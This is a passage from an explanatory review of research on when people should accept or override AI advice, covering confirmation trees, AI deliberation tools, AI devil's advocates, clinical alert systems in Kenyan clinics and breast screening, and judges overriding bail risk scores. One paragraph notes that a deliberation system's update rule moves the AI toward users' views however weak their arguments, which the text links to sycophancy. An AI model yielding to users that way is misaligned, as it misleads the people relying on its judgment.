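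In the running example, an advised person with the same *d*′ but no reluctance or other leaning would score 87.2% instead of 84.5%. The best possible score with that *d*′ is about 90.1%, which would require accepting 98% of the AI's correct opposing answers and 95% of its wrong ones. Someone who distinguishes good advice from bad this poorly should almost always defer to an AI this accurate. Matching the 92.8% of an independent tie-breaker would require a *d*′ of about 1.5, more than three times as high. Explanations from the AI did not reliably increase *d*′ or reduce the reluctance.

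### Keeping a person for accuracy alone

In the tree, two people overrule the AI only when they separately reach the opposite answer. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)). Letting them overrule the AI therefore raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than 94% of the time. It would lower accuracy if the AI were right 95% of the time, as the one in the ear study was.

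Because errors overlap in practice, the real limit is lower. In every 100 cases from the ten datasets, tie-breakers performing at the average rates would reject about six of the AI's 21 correct opposing answers and overturn about six of its 13 wrong ones. On average, the procedure would leave accuracy about the same as the AI's alone.

In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three people, using six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people.

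The companion paper also helps to explain why it is useful to replace one of the three voters with an AI. In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled other people's answers more than they resembled the AI's. A second person is therefore more likely than an AI to repeat the first person's mistake, which also limits how much a human tie-breaker can add.

If accuracy on cases like these is the only goal, and the AI is clearly better than the people available, the evidence favours letting the AI decide. Berger and colleagues give other reasons for keeping a person, including legal accountability, public trust and the risk that an AI will fail unexpectedly. The last reason also concerns accuracy, but the datasets don't cover such failures, since every AI in them was working more or less as its developers intended.

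The tree offers little protection against such a failure. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than advised people and 17.2 points less often than people working alone. When the AI was right, the tree was right 10.4 points more often than advised people. If those averages held everywhere, the tree would beat ordinary advice when the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases. An organisation that wants the best average score may therefore need a different procedure from one that wants protection against a bad AI.

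The tree lets an organisation choose which errors it would rather make. An AI usually produces a probability, and somebody has to set the level at which it counts as a "yes". If a screening programme sets that level at zero, the AI flags every patient, and one person who suspects cancer is enough to have the patient called back. If the programme sets it at the maximum, both people have to suspect cancer. Levels in between give different compromises between missed cancers and false alarms. A majority vote of three people can't be adjusted in this way.

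### Showing people a second opinion

A simpler procedure would be to show the first person the second person's answer and let the first decide. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this with online workers who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All the workers received advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw an answer from another worker, who had judged the reviews without the AI's advice.

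A second opinion from another worker made participants follow the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Participants became less likely to follow the AI when the other worker contradicted it, but no more likely when the other worker agreed with it.

A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results and sometimes lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from a different AI, though it always came from a person. The label made little difference, and the results depended on whether the opinion contradicted the first AI.

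Some of the second opinions were poor. One group of participants saw answers from workers who agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, those workers can't have been right on more than 55%, and they must have contradicted a lot of correct advice. The experiment was therefore a hard test for second opinions, and a hospital that asked a competent colleague might do better.

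The participants also may not have read the reviews closely. The median time for the first experiment was 176 seconds, and each of the 20 reviews had at least 280 words. Reading them all in that time would have required a speed of about 1,900 words a minute. Many participants must have skimmed the reviews, so they had little besides the advice on which to base their judgments.

In a third experiment, 336 people worked with or without the option of requesting a second opinion. Among everyone who had the option, the pattern was much the same as in the earlier experiments. But among those who made at least one request, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The result is promising, but people who ask for help may differ from people who don't, and Lu and colleagues found it in only one of the versions they tried.

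Like the tree, this procedure uses a second person, but it only shows the decision-maker a second opinion, so they still have to work out whom to believe. The signal detection figures suggest that people are bad at this. The tree avoids the problem by giving the decision to someone else.

### Discussing the case with the AI

People may also handle disagreement badly because they can't ask the AI about it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets a person and an AI argue over parts of a decision. Participants predicted whether a US university would admit an applicant to a graduate programme. They first stated how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI then showed its own figures, and the two could discuss any attribute on which they differed. Either could revise its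 figures afterwards.

The system combined a small statistical model, which made the predictions, with a language model, which did the talking. The language model also scored the strength of the person's argument from 0 to 1, using criteria such as clarity, logic and evidence. If *S* is that score and *U* is the AI's uncertainty, also from 0 to 1, the AI's new figure for an attribute is

[(1 − *U*) × AI's figure + *S* × person's figure] / (1 − *U* + *S*).

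Suppose the AI thinks that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person thinks that they subtract 5. If the AI's uncertainty is 0.2 and the person's argument scores 0.8, the weights are equal and the AI moves to +4. A weak argument that scores 0.2 still moves it to +9.4. Under this rule, the AI can only move towards the person, and it moves further the better the argument is made, whether or not the person is right. The rule is a reasonable model of compromise, but it builds in some of the pull towards the user that makes sycophancy a problem.

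In the experiment, 153 participants each judged four applicants. Ma and colleagues chose applicants who were hard for both people and the AI to judge, so the AI was right only about half the time.

| | AI with explanations | AI that discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after an initial disagreement | 51% | 23% |
| Over-reliance (wrong when the AI was wrong) | 65% | 47% |
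| Under-reliance (wrong when the AI was right) | 29% | 32% |

Discussion led to more accurate decisions than explanations did, but not significantly more accurate than decisions people made without AI. Participants who discussed the case were also much less likely to give up their own answer. Because the AI could also change its answer, some participants who kept theirs may have ended up agreeing with it.

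The benefit came entirely from people resisting wrong advice, so it depended on the AI being wrong so often. The same statistical model was right about 80% of the time on a broader set of applicants. If the error rates in the table stayed the same for those applicants, accuracy would be about 65% with discussion and 64% with explanations. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations would give slightly higher accuracy than discussion. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might well discuss easier cases differently. But the experiment supports discussion mainly for cases where the AI has no better record than the person, which is also where Ma and colleagues recommend it.

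This experiment is one of the few in which an AI could reply to participants, but it does not show whether the conversation itself helped. This is because participants in the discussion group also had to set out their view of every attribute before seeing the AI's, while the comparison group gave only an overall prediction. Writing down one's reasons first may account for some of the improvement, and would be easier to arrange than a discussion.

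### Assigned dissent and real dissent

A *devil's advocate* has the job of arguing against a group's view, whether or not they believe the argument. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, review the problems that people have in this role. They tend to argue weakly for positions they don't hold, and their colleagues may come to dislike them. Giving the job to an AI spares people from being disliked, but it doesn't make the dissent more genuine.

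An AI instructed to oppose whatever the group prefers will oppose a good plan as readily as a bad one, so its disagreement is no evidence about the plan's quality, although one of its arguments might be. This differs from the other disagreements in this section, such as when a diagnostic AI contradicts a doctor. The diagnostic AI's answer is evidence about the patient because it depends on the patient's scan.

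There is some evidence that assigned dissent can improve accuracy. Han and Martelaro report that an AI devil's advocate could improve decisions under the right conditions, citing an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which groups predicted risks with its help. Most of the newer studies did not measure accuracy, and several used tasks with no correct answer.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 Koreans into 12 chat groups to make decisions such as which employee to promote. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. In one of the two tasks, an AI posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Participants' satisfaction with the outcome was 5.89 on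 a seven-point scale with the AI and 5.31 without it. How safe they felt speaking up did not change significantly.

A larger study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), added a way for the junior member of a group to object anonymously. In half of the 24 groups, the junior could privately send the AI an objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. The AI also posted counterarguments it had generated itself, so that the seniors couldn't tell which came from the junior.

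| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The juniors were happier when the AI invented objections than when it passed on theirs. Interviews suggest this was because the juniors watched the group dismiss their opinions and couldn't defend them without revealing whose they were. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the AI passed on the juniors' real objections, they looked like objections it had been assigned to make, and the seniors treated them that way.

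The gain in satisfaction from the AI's own counterarguments is not well established. Two papers report it, but the juniors' scores for that condition match in both, so the larger study seems to include the same 12 groups rather than repeat the result with new ones. That means there were only 12 juniors in each AI condition. Final decisions still followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, so the ratings show that people can feel better about a discussion that barely changes the decision. Because the tasks had no right answer, the results can't show whether the groups should have listened to the juniors more.

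Han and Martelaro studied both what people did and what they reported. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students reflected on their own, a third answered written questions about whom their design might upset, and a third faced an AI that raised hostile objections on behalf of residents and city staff. For example, the AI pointed out that some older people don't use smartphones or computers, and one student changed an online chatbot so that it would pass callers to the city's telephone service.

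Students who faced the AI's objections edited an average of 1.93 ideas, compared with 0.53 for those who reflected alone. They also reported more reconsideration, averaging 5.47 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.00. Students given written questions averaged 1.60 edits, not significantly fewer than the AI group, and reported the same average level of reconsideration as that group. Much of the benefit seems to come from having to think about objections at all, which written questions can also prompt. The AI's advantage was that its objections were specific to the student's design. Three of the 15 students with written questions changed nothing, and one of them said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts were.

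No independent judge assessed whether the revised websites were better, and the students' own ratings of how well they had met the brief did not differ significantly between the groups. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the AI. Han and Martelaro see a danger in this confidence, because the students could not learn from the AI how many residents shared its objections, or which objections it had missed.

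## Clinical systems in use

Clinicians who use an AI adviser at work can do most of what the experiments ruled out, but real cases don't come with known correct answers. Researchers can therefore use clinic records to measure how often clinicians act on an AI's objections, but can rarely tell from them how often clinicians should have done so.

One of the best-documented systems is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients there, often with no specialist to ask.

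### Green, yellow and red alerts

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the system works. The officer types notes into the patient's electronic record. Each time she finishes a main part of it, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes without the patient's name to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

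- **Green** means no concerns, and the officer sees only a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which she can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and she has to acknowledge it before she can continue.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can leave everything as it was. If she changes the record, the model checks it again and may return a different colour. She can't argue with AI Consult, but she can add missing facts to the record. Some red alerts concern a gap in the notes, such as missing vital signs, so they don't always mean that the AI would recommend different treatment.

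OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) includes the record of a visit in which the officer diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. A blood test showed low haemoglobin and very small red blood cells, which are signs of anaemia, but the diagnosis did not mention them. AI Consult flagged the omission and suggested looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease. The officer then added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

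The alert was clearly a useful disagreement, because the officer had overlooked an abnormal result. The final record lists no iron test, although AI Consult had suggested considering one, so iron deficiency was still a guess. The officer also kept the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, even though a test for the most common bacterial cause was negative and she had added a low score for that infection. Other bacteria can cause tonsillitis, so the diagnosis may have been correct. If it was wrong, the AI's published response falsely confirmed it by not questioning it.

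### How many alerts stayed red

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Penda tracked the share of visits that officers *left in red*, meaning the last response on at least one part of the record was red.

| Share of visits | Officers who saw alerts | Officers who did not |
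|---|---|---|
| First response red | 45%, falling to 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Left in red | 35–40%, falling to 20% | About 40% throughout |

At first, the alerts made almost no difference. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that the software was often too slow to be useful. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when it was awkward to change the plan. According to OpenAI, many did not realise that red alerts were important. A log of these visits would have recorded many overrides, even though many officers had never considered the AI's advice.

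Penda then made the software faster, coached officers to write their notes during the visit, and sent each officer their left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues. The rate halved. Officers also triggered fewer red alerts, which suggests they had learned from earlier ones. But the improvement was uneven, and towards the end the officers who left the most alerts unresolved began to leave more.

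Ranking officers by this measure is a problem because an officer can turn an alert green by writing a better note without treating the patient differently. Officers with AI Consult did begin writing longer notes, which averaged about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the added text was surely useful detail, but the longer notes make the falling rate weaker evidence of better care.

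### Were the officers right to ignore the alerts?

The study covered 39,849 visits. Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians to review the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had used AI Consult. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%.

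The reviewers also judged whether the final colour matched the quality of care. These figures include visits in which the officer could not see the alerts.

| Final colour for that part of the record | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were informative, so an officer who habitually ignored red alerts would have made more mistakes. But in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis stayed red, the reviewers found no serious diagnostic error, so officers who ignored the alerts in those visits may well have been right. The green row is also worrying, because the reviewers found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the AI did not flag the treatment.

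The reviewers' ratings are a weak standard, though. When two reviewers rated the same record, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also saw only what the officer had written. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it, which is another reason to want an independent test.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gates Foundation-funded trial at Penda's 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians graded 2,000 of the records. With AI Consult, the odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as without it, and the odds of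 an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

Patients did not clearly benefit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

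Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the trial's result for treatment failures as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That description omits that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. The result is too uncertain to show whether AI Consult helped. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and one of them, Bilal Mateen, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

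A larger trial might find a benefit, but another possible explanation for better records with similar outcomes is that the panel was grading better notes as well as better medicine. Several decisions that the researchers measured directly hardly changed. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI Consult and 79% without it, and started treatment for high blood pressure about equally often. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the trial appeared. A newer one would probably give better advice, although officers would still have to act on it.

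The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

| What officers did after a red alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

Partial compliance was therefore the usual response. The panel judged 716 of the officers' responses (71.6%) unjustified. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses involved following some or all of it. Even if the panel judged every outright rejection and every case of full compliance unjustified, it must also have faulted at least half of the partial responses.

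In the panel's view, these officers relied on the AI too little. But the panel had seen the AI's advice and may not have known why an officer rejected part of it. In the 2025 study, officers had asked Penda to make the tool recommend locally available drugs. An officer who ignores a suggestion because the pharmacy doesn't stock the drug may look careless if she doesn't record the reason.

Officers using an earlier version of AI Consult seem to have followed much of its potentially harmful advice while leaving most of the risks in their own notes uncorrected. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get the AI's advice. The advice led to no changes in 62% of them. The AI made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and officers seem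 to have adopted 67 of these at least partly. Where an officer's first notes contained a risk, the advice led them to remove or reduce it in only about 18% of cases. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful recommendations.

### Harm after unheeded alerts

During the ten weeks of the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients whose officers had AI Consult. In three of those seven, Penda's reviewers thought a red or yellow alert would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the officer had seen and followed it. One of these patients was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the baby's breathing.

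It is unclear whether the officer saw the red alerts, because the death occurred early in the study, when alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. An officer without access to AI Consult treated a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who also died. The software had produced red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them.

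Korom and colleagues describe both deaths as potentially preventable with correct use of AI Consult. That seems fair, given what the alerts recommended, but neither death is a clear case of a person overriding an AI. The reports were also made by starting with patients who came to harm and then looking for an alert. Since officers left between 20% and 40% of visits in red, some harmed patients would have had an unheeded alert even if the alerts had been useless. To measure the danger of ignoring alerts, researchers would have to compare patients whose officers followed the alerts with similar patients whose officers did not.

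The trial did not make that comparison. It recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. This finding is reassuring about harm from the tool's advice, but it does not show how much harm officers caused by rejecting good advice.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many unimportant alerts stop paying attention to them, which is called *alert fatigue*. AI Consult returned about seven or eight responses per visit, although many were green and did not interrupt anyone. In early tests, acknowledging one red alert could make the software check notes that the officer had not finished writing, which produced another red alert. Penda fixed this and relaxed the standard for a complete patient history, because missing details were triggering too many red alerts.

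Some officers still complained about repeated false alarms. One said the tool turned red when she prescribed injections, even after she had written that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Her persistent disagreement with the tool seems to reveal a fault in the software, but if Penda looked only at her left-in-red rate, it might conclude that she needed coaching.

Doctors can also avoid disagreement by not asking for advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of SHAKED, an optional AI adviser in a hospital emergency department. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift, so after four hours they would be about a quarter of what they were at the start. A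 department that counted only overrides would probably record fewer disagreements late in a shift, when a tired doctor might most need a second opinion.

### Heart scans

AI Consult responds to a clinician's notes, whereas many medical AI systems interpret images independently. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* compared cardiologists with EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease in ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The 854 patients came from a trial in which cardiologists received the software's report.

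| | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI could not read the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist found signs of disease | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Cardiologist found none | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Cardiologist could not tell | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The software and the cardiologists agreed on 60% of patients and disagreed on 13.2%. The software rejected another 26.1% of scans for poor image quality, whereas the cardiologists found only 1.2% inconclusive.

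Nearly all of the agreement concerned patients who seemed healthy. Cardiologists found signs of disease in 115 cases where the AI could read the scan, and the AI contradicted them in 77 of those (67%). The AI reported a high risk in 74 cases, and the cardiologist had found nothing in 36 of them. A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide frequent disagreement about the patients who may need treatment.

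Some of these conflicts may be less serious than they look, because the cardiologists and the AI were assessing slightly different things. The cardiologists looked for signs that part of the heart was short of blood, while the AI estimated whether an artery was at least 70% blocked. A patient with a smaller blockage could still have too little blood reaching part of the heart.

Among patients whose scans both the AI and the cardiologist could interpret, disagreement was more common in those with existing coronary disease (28%, compared with 16% of those without), diabetes (26% and 16%) and high blood pressure (22% and 14%). The researchers suggest that the AI performs worse on these patients because it uses only the images, while the cardiologist also knows their history. This is plausible, but the difference could also arise because these patients are more likely to have something wrong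 with their hearts, and the AI and cardiologist seldom disagreed about hearts that looked healthy.

If doctors diagnosed every patient whom either the cardiologist or the AI judged positive, the share of patients diagnosed would rise from 17.9% to 22.1%. The researchers see this as a way to find patients whom cardiologists might miss. The 36 additional patients could equally be false alarms, and the study does not compare either reading with a later test that could show which was correct.

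The researchers also surveyed 61 British cardiologists about AI tools in general. The cardiologists said they would usually order more tests if they disagreed with the AI. To take no further action, they would need to be 69% confident in their own diagnosis, on average, if only they had found disease, and 65% if only the AI had. In the first case, the required confidence was about eight percentage points higher for each step up a five-point scale of trust in AI. Some cardiologists also worried about legal liability.

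### Clinicians who never changed course

Clinicians may not act as they say they would. Johnson, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system*, studied a much older kind of adviser, which used national guidelines to recommend tests and medicines for patients with chest pain. Researchers sat in on 40 consultations at an English hospital trust. Clinicians disagreed with the software's advice about tests in almost half of the consultations, and they kept their original decision whenever they disagreed.

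In two-thirds of the observed cases, the clinician consulted the software only after telling the patient the decision and after the patient had left. Some clinicians also chose their answers to the software's questions so that it would recommend what they already wanted. The software's recommendation then matched their decision without having influenced it.

Johnson and colleagues also found that patients' tests matched the software's recommendations in 74% of cases before the clinics had the software and 75% afterwards. A hospital that saw only the second figure might conclude that its doctors followed the advice three-quarters of the time, when they would have done much the same without it.

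The clinicians had some good reasons to disagree. The software did not use the results of treadmill tests, which the clinic still relied on for most patients, and it sometimes recommended scans that were hard to get. But the timing problem was the same one Penda found ten years later. Penda's results suggest that clinicians can respond differently if they get the advice in time to use it.

### Breast screening and the consensus meeting

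In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either finds it suspicious, a meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Several studies have added an AI as a third reader. The meeting works rather like the tie-breaker in a hybrid confirmation tree, except that its members discuss the case and know who flagged it.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this arrangement with 15,356 women in Germany. The two radiologists did not see the AI's result during their first reading, but it was available at their meeting with a programme director.

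| | At least one radiologist suspicious | Only the AI suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the meeting | 1,403 | 861 |
| Women recalled | 689 (49%) | 149 (17%) |
| Cancers found | 105 | 10 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 15 | 7 |

The AI increased the number of cancers found by 9.5%, with about 86 extra discussions and 15 extra recalls for each additional cancer. It also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, and these were often more dangerous than the ones only the AI found. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type, while all nine invasive cancers that only the AI detected were of a lower-risk type.

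The meeting rejected 712 of the flags that came only from the AI. Lehnen and colleagues classified a case as negative if the meeting recommended no further tests, so all 712 rejections count as correct by definition, even though some of the women may have had undetected cancer.

Radiologists at the meetings in a larger trial, ScreenTrustCAD, were even less willing to act on the AI's flags. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist and 57.2% of those flagged by both. But according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, recalls that began with an AI flag were 85% more likely to reveal cancer than those that began with one radiologist's flag.

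This could mean that the meetings required stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag and missed some cancers as a result, but it doesn't prove it. A meeting that recalls only the five most alarming cases out of 100 will often be right about those five, whether or not any of the other 95 women have cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the trial's earlier results had raised concerns that radiologists agreed too often with the AI's false alarms and too rarely with its correct flags.

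The AI's threshold also affects how often radiologists should reject its flags. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, there was about one cancer for every 100 AI-only flags. The nationwide German programme that Eisemann and colleagues studied reserved its alerts for highly suspicious images, and those alerts led to a cancer diagnosis several times as often. The comparison is rough because the systems and procedures differed, but rejecting most flags would be a much bigger mistake in the nationwide programme.

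A full meeting may not be necessary. Lehnen and colleagues describe a study by Ng and colleagues in which one radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, and the cancer detection rate rose by 7%. That is close to the 9.5% gain from the meetings, and it required fewer people.

### Looking for missed diagnoses

A hospital can also use disagreements to check past decisions. In a *mismatch audit*, the AI examines the same cases as the clinicians without showing them its answers, and someone reviews the cases where the two differ. Penda's silent alerts worked this way, which is how its reviewers knew the software had flagged the young adult with chest pain.

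Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a British screening site that ran AI software on nearly 10,000 mammograms. Its mistakes did not affect patients because the software ran silently. Staff recorded the cases that the AI had flagged and the radiologists had not, and concluded that the software was not yet accurate enough for the national screening programme.

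Auditors can also begin with patients who were later found to be ill. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined cancers that appeared between screening rounds in a Swiss programme from 2010 to 2019. Radiologists reviewing the earlier mammograms judged that 31.1% of these cancers had potentially been missed, and the AI also identified abnormalities in a sizeable share. This percentage depends on the method, because reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer may see signs they would otherwise have overlooked.

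In 26.1% of the cases in the Swiss audit, radiologists had noticed an abnormality at the earlier screening and discussed it at a consensus meeting. They ordered further tests in only about half of these cases, and the tests found no cancer. An AI that flagged the same abnormalities would have added no new information, so using it in the first reading might not have changed the decision.

### Who was right?

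A clinic can sometimes settle a disagreement by investigating it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had ignored the alert, the record would probably have shown a baby with a cold and an unnecessary alert from the AI.

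Clinics learn more about the alerts they follow than about the ones they reject. Asking patients how they feel only partly solves this, because people can recover after the wrong treatment and be pleased with it. In the 2025 Penda study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A researcher who treated staying with the clinic as a sign of good care would have rated the inappropriate prescriptions as better.

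It would be better to test patients regardless of what the clinician and the AI decided. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a language model that advised health workers at two Nigerian clinics. A laboratory can test for malaria without knowing whether the clinician or the AI suspected it. Breast screening is harder to evaluate this way because a programme can't biopsy every woman whom only the AI flagged. It could recall a random sample of the women whose flags the review meeting rejected, or follow all of them for several years and count the cancers diagnosed.

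## Records of judges and child-protection workers who override risk scores

Courts and child-protection agencies are good places to study overrides, since some have used risk scores for years and keep a record of each decision. Some of these overrides are harder to check than those in breast screening, where a programme can count later cancers among women whose AI flags it rejected. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody sees what that person would have done if released. The scores are much simpler than current AI models, so these studies are better evidence of how people override advice than of how good the advice could be.

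### How the scores advise

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where software adds up points for factors such as previous convictions and age at first arrest, then converts them into scores from 1 to 6. The software recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for risk of a new crime and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. The judge can override either recommendation for any reason.

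In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a child abuse and neglect hotline and decide which families the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the first version used county records to predict whether the county would later remove a child from home and whether someone would report the child again. Screeners saw the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Screeners could still override the label and decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved.

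### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but not quite the same 80, and the judge decides who is released.

| | Defendants | Missed court or arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 70 | 9 |
| Only the judge would release | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 10 | unknown |
| Neither would release | 10 | unknown |

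Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 (15%) got into trouble. The algorithm's figure could be from 9 to 19 out of 80 (11% to 24%), because the judge jailed ten of the people it would have released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, since the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. They could assume that the ten jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but only by also assuming that the judge saw nothing the score had missed, which is what they want to find out.

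When Angelova and colleagues made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge on a given shift sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, so the outcomes of nearly all their defendants are known. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if the court released them all. They repeated the calculation for defendants at or below each risk score to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm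 had decided.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

The records covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated the misconduct rate among the 85% whom the algorithm ranked as safest. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking, and overrode its recommendations only because she wanted to release more people, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. Any gap therefore reflects how well she predicted misconduct.

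By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. The result was similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% got into trouble. If 14.7% of all defendants would get into trouble when released, the rate for those jailed would be about 9%, which would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released. That is possible, but the uncertainty in the 14.7% alone means the rate for jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

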